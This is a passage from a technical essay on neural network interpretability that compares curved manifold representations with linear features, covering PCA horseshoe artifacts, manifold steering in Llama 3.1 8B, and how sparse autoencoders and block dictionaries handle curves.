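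Changing the axes with an invertible matrix can turn a circle into an ellipse, but it can't turn a curve into a line, and two classes that a flat cut separates can still be separated by one. The choice of axes therefore affects the roundness of a loop, the spacing of its points and the strength of its ringing, but not whether a code is straight, curved or linearly unreadable. The choice is more limited just before a ReLU or normalisation step, because few matrices can pass through such a step without changing the result.

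### Why gradual change produces horseshoes

Smooth arcs and waves also appear in data unrelated to neural networks. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between each pair of members by how often the two disagreed, then mapped the members using a method closely related to PCA. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

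To explain the horseshoes, Diaconis and colleagues imagined politicians evenly spaced along a left–right line. Given the exact distances between them, the method reproduces the line. But Diaconis and colleagues assumed that only small distances are reliable, so they replaced each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which barely changes small distances but compresses large ones. The two ends are then too close together for all the points to fit on a straight line, so the map bends.

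They worked out the shape of the bend. With x running from 0 to 1 and angles in radians, each component is approximately a sine or cosine wave with a frequency a, and its variance is proportional to 1/(1 + a²):

| Component | Wave | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sin(3.67(x − ½)) | 52% |
| 2 | cos(6.39(x − ½)) | 18% |
| 3 | sin(9.63(x − ½)) | 8% |
| 4 | cos(12.62(x − ½)) | 5% |

Component 1 mostly rises from one end of the line to the other, while component 2 is low at both ends and high in the middle. Plotted against each other, they make a horseshoe whose tips curl slightly inwards. The order of points along a horseshoe can still be informative. For example, the order of the real politicians broadly matched two published ratings of how liberal they were.

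Geneticists had a similar problem with maps of human populations. From the late 1970s onwards, maps of principal components showed striking gradients and waves (Novembre and Stephens, 2008, *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*). According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, researchers first interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient expansions, until Novembre and Stephens showed that similar gradients can arise when populations are genetically less alike the farther apart they are.

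Unlike the voting data, activations are already points in a space, and PCA only rotates them, so an arc in the plot reflects a real bend. But the bend may be a by-product of gradual change rather than a shape the network needs. Even a random walk can produce one. Suppose the average activation moves a fixed distance for each additional character, each time in a new random direction among thousands. The squared distance between two points then grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. PCA turns this walk into cosine waves, the first three of which account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first two form an arch when plotted against each other.

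Some of the evidence for Haiku's character-count curve looks weaker when compared with a random walk. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among its 150 averages, but they would account for about 91% in a random walk. Sine and cosine waves explained at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of components. In a random walk, six waves explain 83%, eight percentage points less than six components. Neither result shows that the curve's shape serves a purpose. The attention heads that line up each count with a slightly larger line width are much better evidence, because gradual change in the activations wouldn't produce weights that do this.

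### How to check that a curve is more than gradual change

The differences between the averages for neighbouring values can separate several cases that look alike in a PCA plot. Researchers can compare the directions of these steps:

- On a line, all the steps point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1.
- On a smooth curve, neighbouring steps are nearly parallel and steps further apart point in different directions.
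- In a random walk, even neighbouring steps are unrelated, with a similarity near 0.
- If noise dominates the averages, neighbouring steps have a similarity of about −0.5, because they share one noisy average that counts positively in one step and negatively in the other.

Another check is to leave out one value and predict its average from the rest. This is useful because many fitted curves pass exactly through every average, so they would fit any set of points. With 150 values on a plain circle, the midpoint of a value's two neighbours is off by about 2% of the distance between consecutive values. In a random walk, it is off by about 71%.

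The frequencies of the waves also help. When a quantity has two ends, gradual change produces components with different frequencies, and the slowest waves account for most of the variance. In a random walk through 100 numbers, waves with a period of 10 would account for only about 0.6% of the variance. The repeating patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J's numbers are therefore unlikely to be a horseshoe effect. For cyclic quantities such as months, gradual change around the cycle produces matching sine and cosine waves, so we would expect a circle anyway.

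Shuffling the labels is a weaker control because it shows only that the order of the values matters, which is also true of any quantity that changes gradually. A better comparison is a gradually changing quantity that should not improve the model's predictions if tracked precisely, or the same quantity in an untrained network. Researchers can also remove the pattern expected from gradual change before looking for structure. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) does this for genetic data by combining PCA with a model of how correlation depends on distance.

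These checks can't rule out every kind of smooth drift, and they don't show whether later layers depend on the curve. For the same reason, Engels and colleagues needed to supplement their irreducibility scores with interventions.

### Following the curve or cutting across it

Editing activations can directly test whether a layer stores a quantity on a straight line or a curve. A straight path between the activations for two values passes through all the values between them if the layer uses a line, but if it uses a curve, the path leaves the curve and crosses activations that the model may never produce.

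When a code can't be read linearly, adding a fixed vector has no consistent effect. In the simplified country code, moving two units to the right takes a sentence without a country from (−3, 1) to (−1, 1), which counts as having a country. The same edit takes a sentence with a country from (1, 0.33) to (3, 0.33), which counts as not having one. That is why the successful edits in the BlueDot classifier moved activations towards or away from the centre.

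In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28, near the end of the model, over all questions with the same answer. They then reduced the averages to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that here passes through every average.

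Wurgaft and colleagues then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens combined. They took the square root of each probability, which makes ordinary distance a sensible measure of the difference between two lists.

They made three comparisons:

- They correlated distances between activations with distances along the output curve. They measured the distances between activations both along the activation curve and in a straight line.
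- They moved activations from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, along the curve or straight across, and measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve. The table gives the sum over all 50 points, so lower numbers mean more normal outputs.
- They worked backwards from the output curve. Starting from a straight path, an optimisation procedure searched for activations that make the outputs follow the output curve. They then measured how closely the resulting path matched the activation curve.

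| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Distance from normal outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Distance from normal outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match to the activation curve (R²), optimised path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
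| Match to the activation curve (R²), straight path | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The curve did better than the straight line on every measure. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability tended to jump between answers that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint of these paths, the combined probability of all tokens that aren't possible answers sometimes exceeded that of any single answer.

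### How much the comparison shows

The correlations are the weakest of the three results. If two curves pass through the same ages in the same order with fairly even steps, distances along both grow with the difference in age. The two sets of distances then correlate strongly even if the curves have quite different shapes.

The distances from normal outputs are easier to interpret as averages per point. Each distance is −log Σ√(pq), where p and q are the probabilities in the two lists and the sum is their overlap. Identical lists have a distance of zero. For ages, the average distance is 0.27 on the straight path and 0.10 on the curved one, or overlaps of about 76% and 90%. For weekdays, both paths have overlaps of 98% or more, so even the straight path mostly produced outputs close to normal ones. The measure also does not detect teleportation, because a sudden jump from a normal "Tuesday"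 output to a normal "Friday" output adds nothing to the distance.

The two kinds of path differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in shape. Edits along the curve replaced only the 64 components, while edits along the straight path replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages, which erased information specific to the prompt. A straight path within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

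Even with that correction, the ordered transitions would partly follow from how the curve is constructed. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which were taken from cases where the model gave those days as its answer. Joining the same averages with short straight lines would probably give a similar order. To test whether the smooth curve matters between the averages, researchers could compare it with those short lines, or fit it without Wednesday's average and check whether it still produces "Wednesday" in the right place.

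Teleportation rules out a line, but it doesn't fit a flat circle either. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, and later layers score each day by its dot product with the activation. Halfway along the straight path from Tuesday to Friday, Tuesday and Friday each score 0.05, while Wednesday and Thursday each score 0.20. The output would still pass through the days in order, though with little confidence. If each day had its own perpendicular axis, Tuesday and Friday would each score 0.5 halfway and the days between them would score 0. Teleportation therefore suggests that the days occupy more dimensions than a flat circle, as they would if the curve had faster waves or if each day had a separate direction.

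The backwards search is better evidence for the curve, because it started from a straight line and didn't use the activation curve as a target. But Wurgaft and colleagues helped the search by restricting it to the first 32 of the 64 components. For months, letters and ages, they also penalised paths whose vectors were unusually long or short, because the search could otherwise end up in a region of very long vectors. Other activations can apparently produce similar outputs, so the outputs alone don't determine the curve.

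All four tasks also make a match between activations and outputs likely, because the outputs are the weekdays, months, letters and ages themselves and the edits happen close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they studied simple concepts and single next tokens, and that fitting the curves mostly relied on knowing the order of the values. They also acknowledge that they didn't edit intermediate quantities, such as the character count in Haiku.

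### A grid that the model learns from its prompt

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk through the grid. The model's average activations for the last word came to lie on a curved surface that reflected the grid. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the surface of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a larger grid wrapped into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

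Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predicted position almost entirely vertically, and moving along the other shifted it almost entirely horizontally. Edits along a straight line again made the position jump. Because the researchers chose the arrangement of words, the model must have built the surface from the prompt rather than learned it from word statistics in its training data.

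### The car in the valley

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* compares curved and straight paths through the activations of a video model, which predicts the next frame of a simple simulation of a car driving in a valley between two hills. The model turns each image into 64 numbers, and the activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When Goodfire's researchers moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it along straight paths, the image became garbled. Some of the straight paths also crossed the activation for an entirely different position, and the car jumped there.

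The curve nearly closes into a loop, because images of the car at the left-hand wall and at the goal on the right produce similar activations. Wurgaft and colleagues, who report the same experiment in more detail, still found that a linear probe recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95. The loop bends through enough dimensions for a weighted sum of activations to track position closely, so the probe's result doesn't reveal that straight edits will fail.

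Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.996 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. This is weak evidence about the model's behaviour, because they calculated the "outputs" from the activations. Each output was a list of probabilities for the car's position, based on how close the activation was to each point on the activation curve. The predicted images are better evidence because they come from the model itself, but the researchers show them for only one pair of positions.

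### A shape that the network ignores

A network can contain a clear shape without using it. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained a small text classifier to store a yes-or-no feature on a sphere, with positive examples closer to the centre than negative ones. A probe that measured distance from the centre recovered the feature with an AUC of 0.9998. But switching the code between positive and negative positions changed the classifier's output score by only 0.019 on average, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 50.5%. The later layers evidently got nearly all their information about the feature from elsewhere.

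Probing or plotting the sphere could not have revealed this, because it depends on the weights of later layers. Editing the sphere can reveal it, but a failed edit doesn't prove that later layers ignore a code. Those layers may combine the code with a second copy that the edit didn't change, or the edit may have missed the relevant dimensions.

A successful edit doesn't always show that the shape matters, since removing a subspace or swapping two values can work equally well when the code is a straight line. To show that a network depends on a curve, researchers have to compare edits that move activations to points on the curve with edits to the same dimensions that move them off it. They also have to check that random edits of the same size have less effect.

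### The tests compared

| Test | Straight line | Curve | Linearly unreadable code | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on new examples | Succeeds | Usually succeeds | Fails | Success shows that the information is linearly readable. Failure alone shows little. |
| Linear probe outside its training range | Succeeds if values are evenly spaced | Gets worse with distance | Fails | Success favours a line. Failure may reflect uneven spacing. |
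| Nonlinear probe with controls | Little or no better than a linear probe | Often only slightly better | Much better | The layer contains the information in a form that is fairly easy to extract. |
| PCA of averages | One main component | Several components, often arcs and waves | May show nothing | The averages have this arrangement. The network may not use it. |
| Directions of steps and left-out values | Steps are parallel | Steps turn gradually, and neighbours predict a left-out value | Doesn't apply to a yes-or-no feature | A smooth bend is more than noise or a random walk. |
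| Removing a subspace or swapping values | Changes the output | Changes the output | Changes the output if the edit covers the code | Later layers use the information, whatever its shape. |
| Straight path compared with curved path | Both pass through the values in order | The straight path may skip values or garble the output | A fixed edit affects different inputs in opposite ways | Skipped values rule out a line. They don't separate a smooth curve from many separate directions. |
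| Search for activations that produce chosen outputs | Finds a line | Finds a path close to the curve | May find different paths from different starting points | The outputs favour this shape, within the dimensions and limits of the search. |

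## Is a curve one feature or many directions?

Researchers can agree that a network uses a curve and still disagree about how many features the curve contains. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count of a line along one curve, but Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary that describes this curve with ten features. A complete list of what the model represents might have one entry for the count, or ten, or many more if someone trains a larger dictionary.

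### How an SAE covers a circle

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few directions with non-negative strengths. When activations lie on a curve, training tends to spread the directions along it. Each direction is active over one stretch, and neighbouring directions blend to reconstruct the points between them.

Take a circle of radius 1 and an SAE with four directions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If only one direction can be active at a time, the best reconstruction of the point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the direction at 0 degrees, with a squared error of 0.25. With eight evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is at 45 degrees and the squared error is 0.07.

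If two directions can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. The point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.5 times the direction at 90. But many SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of these strengths, which is 1.37 here. Using eight directions lowers the sum to 1.07, with strengths of 0.37 and 0.71.

| Directions | Furthest a point can be from one | Average squared error, one active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
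|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.006 | 1.006 |

With one active direction, doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter. With two active directions, the error is zero, and adding more directions to the dictionary only reduces the penalty. The table gives the lowest sums possible with exact reconstruction. An SAE that computes each strength with a single ReLU can reconstruct exactly at the lowest sum with four directions, but can only come close with eight or more.

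Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on points from a circle. The directions spread out around the circle, and each was active on a shorter arc as their number grew. The loss fell only slightly as directions were added, but it kept falling until there were dozens of them.

### Can curves use up an SAE's capacity?

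SAEs miss much of what language models represent. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah pointed out that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about individual street intersections. He suspected that most features are too rare for an SAE to learn. Michaud and colleagues considered the possibility that SAEs also miss rare features because common curves take up directions that could have represented them.

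Their model treats training as a problem of allocation. If feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations, and L(nᵢ) is the loss on it when the SAE devotes nᵢ directions to it, the total loss is

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …

Suppose a curve is present in 10% of activations, and one more direction would reduce the loss on it by 0.001. The total loss would then fall by 0.0001. A yes-or-no feature that is present in one activation in 20,000 needs only one direction, which might reduce the loss on it from 1 to 0.1. The total loss would then fall by 0.000045, so the SAE reduces its total loss more by adding another direction to the curve.

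Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n directions is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size, N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were yes-or-no features, yet an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

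Some shapes do absorb directions in this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 directions, with a β of about 0.05. But when they also varied the lengths of the vectors, as happens when a feature has an intensity as well as a value, the loss stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, one for each end of each axis. On a circle, this gives the four-direction solution.

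The likely reason is that a ReLU needs a negative bias to confine a direction to a short arc, which makes the arc's width depend on the intensity. Michaud and colleagues think this result is probably the strongest argument that curves don't cause a problem in practice. They tested ReLU SAEs and a variant with a fixed threshold. A TopK SAE, which keeps the k strongest directions, might still cover a curve finely, because changing the intensity doesn't change which directions are strongest.

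They also looked for crowded curves in real SAEs by checking for directions nearly parallel to their neighbours. They found few in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours never fired. Similar pairs were more common in SAEs for the image classifier InceptionV1, though they could be duplicates. The test can detect only severe crowding, because directions evenly spaced around a plain circle need to number about 26 before neighbours reach a similarity of 0.97. With ten directions, the similarity is only 0.81.

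To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly firing frequency declines from the most common direction to the rarest in two Gemma Scope SAEs. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless range. They left open whether real SAEs have the problem.

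### What SAEs do with curves in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of directions spans the whole shape, and the same group is active at every point.
- Shattering: different directions cover different stretches and are rarely active together.
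- Dilution: many directions overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four directions could be active at once. They split the shapes into pieces when fewer could be active and spread them across too many directions when more could.

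They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many SAE directions it took to reconstruct the curves for concepts such as days and years. Accuracy levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the number of dimensions each curve spans, so they concluded that these SAEs dilute curves. Some of the extra directions are unavoidable, because strengths can't be negative and an SAE may therefore need two directions for each axis.

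Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work for general readers, uses temperature as an example. One SAE feature, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the temperature curve, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. Looking at either feature alone wouldn't suggest a scale.

To represent years, by contrast, most of the SAEs learned some features that are active for years with a particular final digit and others that indicate the decade. The year 1983 is then represented roughly as "1980s" plus "ends in 3". With one feature for each decade and one for each final digit, twenty directions could identify every year in a century.

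Bhalla and colleagues argue that curves explain several known problems with SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same data may learn different features because many different sets of directions can cover a curve equally well. Strengthening one feature may have unpredictable effects because it pushes the activation off the curve. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments in Llama don't test them directly.

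### Recovering a curve from its pieces

If an SAE has divided a curve among many directions, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point in similar ways and found the circles of weekdays and months. But this method can fail because the directions for distant points on a curve may be perpendicular or opposite.

Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active at the same time. They described each feature as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It gives each pattern of features a probability proportional to

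exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is on, and Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j are related once the model has accounted for all the others. If J is strongly positive, the two tend to be on together, as when they span the same shape. If J is strongly negative, they exclude each other, as when they cover different stretches of one curve. Unrelated features have a J near zero, so the method groups features with large values of either sign.

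In Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without any labels. It also found an unexpected group that seems to encode how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues compared the procedure with other measures of similarity in a small test of nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure, how often one feature is on when the other is, separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction didn't separate them.

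Mutual exclusion doesn't prove that there is a curve. Features for French, German and Japanese text also exclude one another, but languages don't have to lie on a scale, so researchers still have to examine the geometry of each group. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing and make the groups less distinct.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

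Goodfire said in its summary that it was developing dictionaries designed for manifolds. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) then introduced block-sparse featurizers, whose basic unit is a block of several directions.

A block assigns each activation a short list of coordinates, which can be negative. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the others to zero. For example, if a block's coordinates are (3, 4), the vector's length of 5 indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its angle of about 53 degrees indicates the feature's value. One block with two directions can reconstruct every point on a circle, at any intensity.

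Fel and colleagues tested three versions of their new method on sums of known shapes. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the shape's variance the block reconstructed. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, while a standard SAE scored 0.53. The SAE's low score isn't surprising, because in their notation each of its blocks has one direction, and a single direction can't reproduce a circle. The data also matched the new method's assumptions exactly.

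They compared their method with two other recent dictionaries whose units have several dimensions. One of them, MFA, scored 0.38 because it treats each activation as coming from a single component, although several shapes contribute to it at once. Adding the components together raised the score to 0.88. The other, SMixAE, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when its coordinates were allowed to be negative and it selected whole blocks.

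For real activations there is no known answer, so Fel and colleagues counted how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Some of these bits specify which directions or blocks are active. Picking 30 directions out of 3,000 takes 239 bits, while picking ten blocks of three directions each out of 1,000 blocks takes 78. The count also includes bits for the coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. On the image model DINOv3, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest.

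Blocks that could use up to 16 directions used only about three dimensions on average. A feature that varies along a circle has one independent value, its position on the circle, but it uses two dimensions, or three if the circle's plane doesn't pass through the origin. An average of three dimensions therefore doesn't mean that the average feature has three independent values.

Earlier researchers had found ten ReLU units for curved edges in InceptionV1, and then additional SAE features, but a single block was active for curved edges of every orientation. As an edge turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed curve. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the output's variance. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for opposite orientations, which may explain why some units respond to both.

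A block describes a flat subspace, not any curve inside it, so finding a good block isn't evidence that its contents are curved. Fel and colleagues derive their method by assuming that a feature's values spread evenly through a solid ball, whereas a curve leaves most of the ball empty. Several straight features that tend to occur together could also be described more compactly as a block.

### A continuous family of directions

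Olah defines linearity by addition and scaling, which allows a curve to be one feature with several dimensions. In Anthropic's notes, he compares such a feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, one for each point on the curve. This explains why linear probes and adding vectors often work on curved codes. A researcher who only wants to detect or strengthen "Tuesday" can use Tuesday's direction and ignore the other days on the circle.

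He proposes continuity as a reason to call such a collection one feature. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the days have meaning too. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday. But separate directions can produce the same result, because half of Tuesday plus half of Wednesday also lies between them. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, this midpoint is only 10% closer to the centre than the days are, and a small variation in intensity would hide that difference.

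Olah also asks whether some directions on the curve are privileged, meaning that they are a particularly natural way to describe it. Privileged directions could arguably be called the features, but if there are none, any list of directions is arbitrary.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues hold that the character count can be correctly described either by which features are active and how strongly, or by the angle along the curve. Ringing can likewise be described as a ripple on the curve or as interference between features with overlapping directions.

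"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" uses the term "complexity tax" for the way the discrete description breaks the model into many small pieces and interactions. Suppose ten features describe the character count and ten describe the line width. A description of an attention head that compares the two then has to cover up to 100 pairs of features. If two curves replace the two sets of features, one rotation describes the whole comparison. Some features in the paper's dictionaries also split according to line width, which adds pieces without revealing a new step in the computation.

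A drawback of the continuous description is that researchers have to know which quantity to look for and how to order its values. This is easy for a character count but hard for something like tone of voice. Gurnee and colleagues themselves needed dictionary features to find the relevant quantities.

### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the view that features are separate directions. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of atoms, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely.

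Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is essentially unique. No other dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer than K directions per input, and a dictionary with fewer directions in total would need at least 2K directions for some inputs. They also prove that larger SAEs should recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common, if researchers choose the number of active directions well.

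Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 directions had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

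The theory also predicts that broad features can disappear and return as SAEs grow. A medium-sized SAE might have directions for "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" but none that is active for all pets, while a larger one has room for all three. Peng and colleagues saw this pattern with the initial letters of words. A feature for words beginning with "a" became worse at intermediate sizes and then recovered at larger ones. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs have as many active directions as the largest ones.

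They suggest that apparent manifolds are consistent with the theory, because correlated activation among atoms is enough to produce a curve even if their directions are unrelated. In their embeddings, small sets of SAE features reproduced the curves for dates and colour codes.

Several directions can together produce a curve, as in the layer of eight ReLU units that encodes an angle. Each unit has its own axis, but neighbouring units are active together, so the activations form a circle in the first two principal components, which account for 84% of the variance.

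The uniqueness proof doesn't cover this case. Units on opposite sides of the circle are never active together, so many combinations never occur. Where three or four units are active, their strengths can't vary freely either, because the angle and the intensity together determine all of them. The proof therefore doesn't establish which directions are right for a curve. On a plain circle, for example, rotating all eight directions by 10 degrees gives a set that works equally well.

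### Can a list of features explain a network?

Both sides might be wrong to treat features as the basic parts of a network. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's computation consists entirely of directions with meanings people can understand, so a long enough list of them would explain the network. The much weaker claim that networks store many properties as directions has plenty of support.

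One reason for doubt is that a list of directions can grow without becoming more informative. Twelve directions for months and 31 for days are enough to describe any date. A larger SAE could instead have a separate direction for each of the 366 dates, which would obscure the fact that a date combines a month and a day.

A network can also follow a rule without representing it as a feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a boundary head attends to the newline when the character count is slightly below the line width. The size of this gap is built into the head's weights, so no activation has to represent it, and even a complete list of features or curves would not include it.

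If the strong hypothesis is false, there should be some mechanisms that neither SAEs nor blocks can capture. The onion code in small GRUs is an example, because the same direction means different things at different scales. This shows that such mechanisms can exist, but not that large models depend on them. Goodfire accepts part of the objection and says researchers also need to know how a network computes with its geometry.

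### Where the accounts make different predictions

SAEs trained separately should place their directions at the same points along a curve if it consists of atoms, and at arbitrary points if it is one continuous feature with evenly spread values. Peng and colleagues found a high rate of matches, which seems to favour atoms, but a similarity of 0.7 allows matched directions to be 45 degrees apart. If two SAEs each cover a plain circle with four evenly spaced directions, every direction in one has a match in the other, whatever the angle between the two sets. A fair test would compare the exact positions of directions along a known curve.

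Even then, stable positions wouldn't prove that the directions are atoms. The character-count features have similar tuning curves in dictionaries of different sizes, but the character-count curve has two ends, and its features respond to wider ranges at higher counts. These two properties could determine the best positions for an SAE's directions even if there were no atoms.

The accounts also make different predictions about larger SAEs. On a plain circle, neighbouring directions become more similar as their number grows, with a similarity of 0 for four directions, 0.71 for eight and 0.97 for 24. The atomic theory predicts that similarity will fall, because the atoms themselves should replace directions that mix several of them. For features that detect the first letters of words, Peng and colleagues found that the median similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 directions to 0.008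 in one with 131,072. The alphabet has an order, but a word's first letter isn't a continuous quantity, so this result is only weak evidence about curves. The same measurement for years or character counts would be more informative.

Editing activations so that Tuesday and Friday are both at full strength could also distinguish the two accounts. If the days are independent atoms, the result should be an ordinary combination that later layers can use. If the weekdays form one feature that takes one value at a time, the result should be an abnormal state or a day in between.

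Existing experiments give evidence for both descriptions. The importance of the angle around Mistral 7B's weekday circle favours a single feature, but straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B skip days, which suggests more separate directions. The Llama experiment edited a layer close to the output, where each possible answer needs its own score, so both descriptions could be right in different layers.

### When both descriptions fit

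Experiments on the eight-unit layer's activations cannot decide between a loop and eight directions, because both describe exactly the same points. One reason to treat the units as privileged is that ReLU acts on each of them separately, as it does on the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues attribute the many SAE features for curved edges to the SAE and not to the network, but the ten curve detectors are part of the network, and each has its own incoming weights.

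The residual stream of a language model has no such units, and a layer can read any direction in it. Stretches of a curve are meaningful parts of the computation if the next layer contains units that each respond to one stretch. But if an attention head rotates the whole curve, dividing the curve only makes the head harder to describe. One model can use the same curve in both ways, so the number of features may depend on which later component a researcher is trying to explain.
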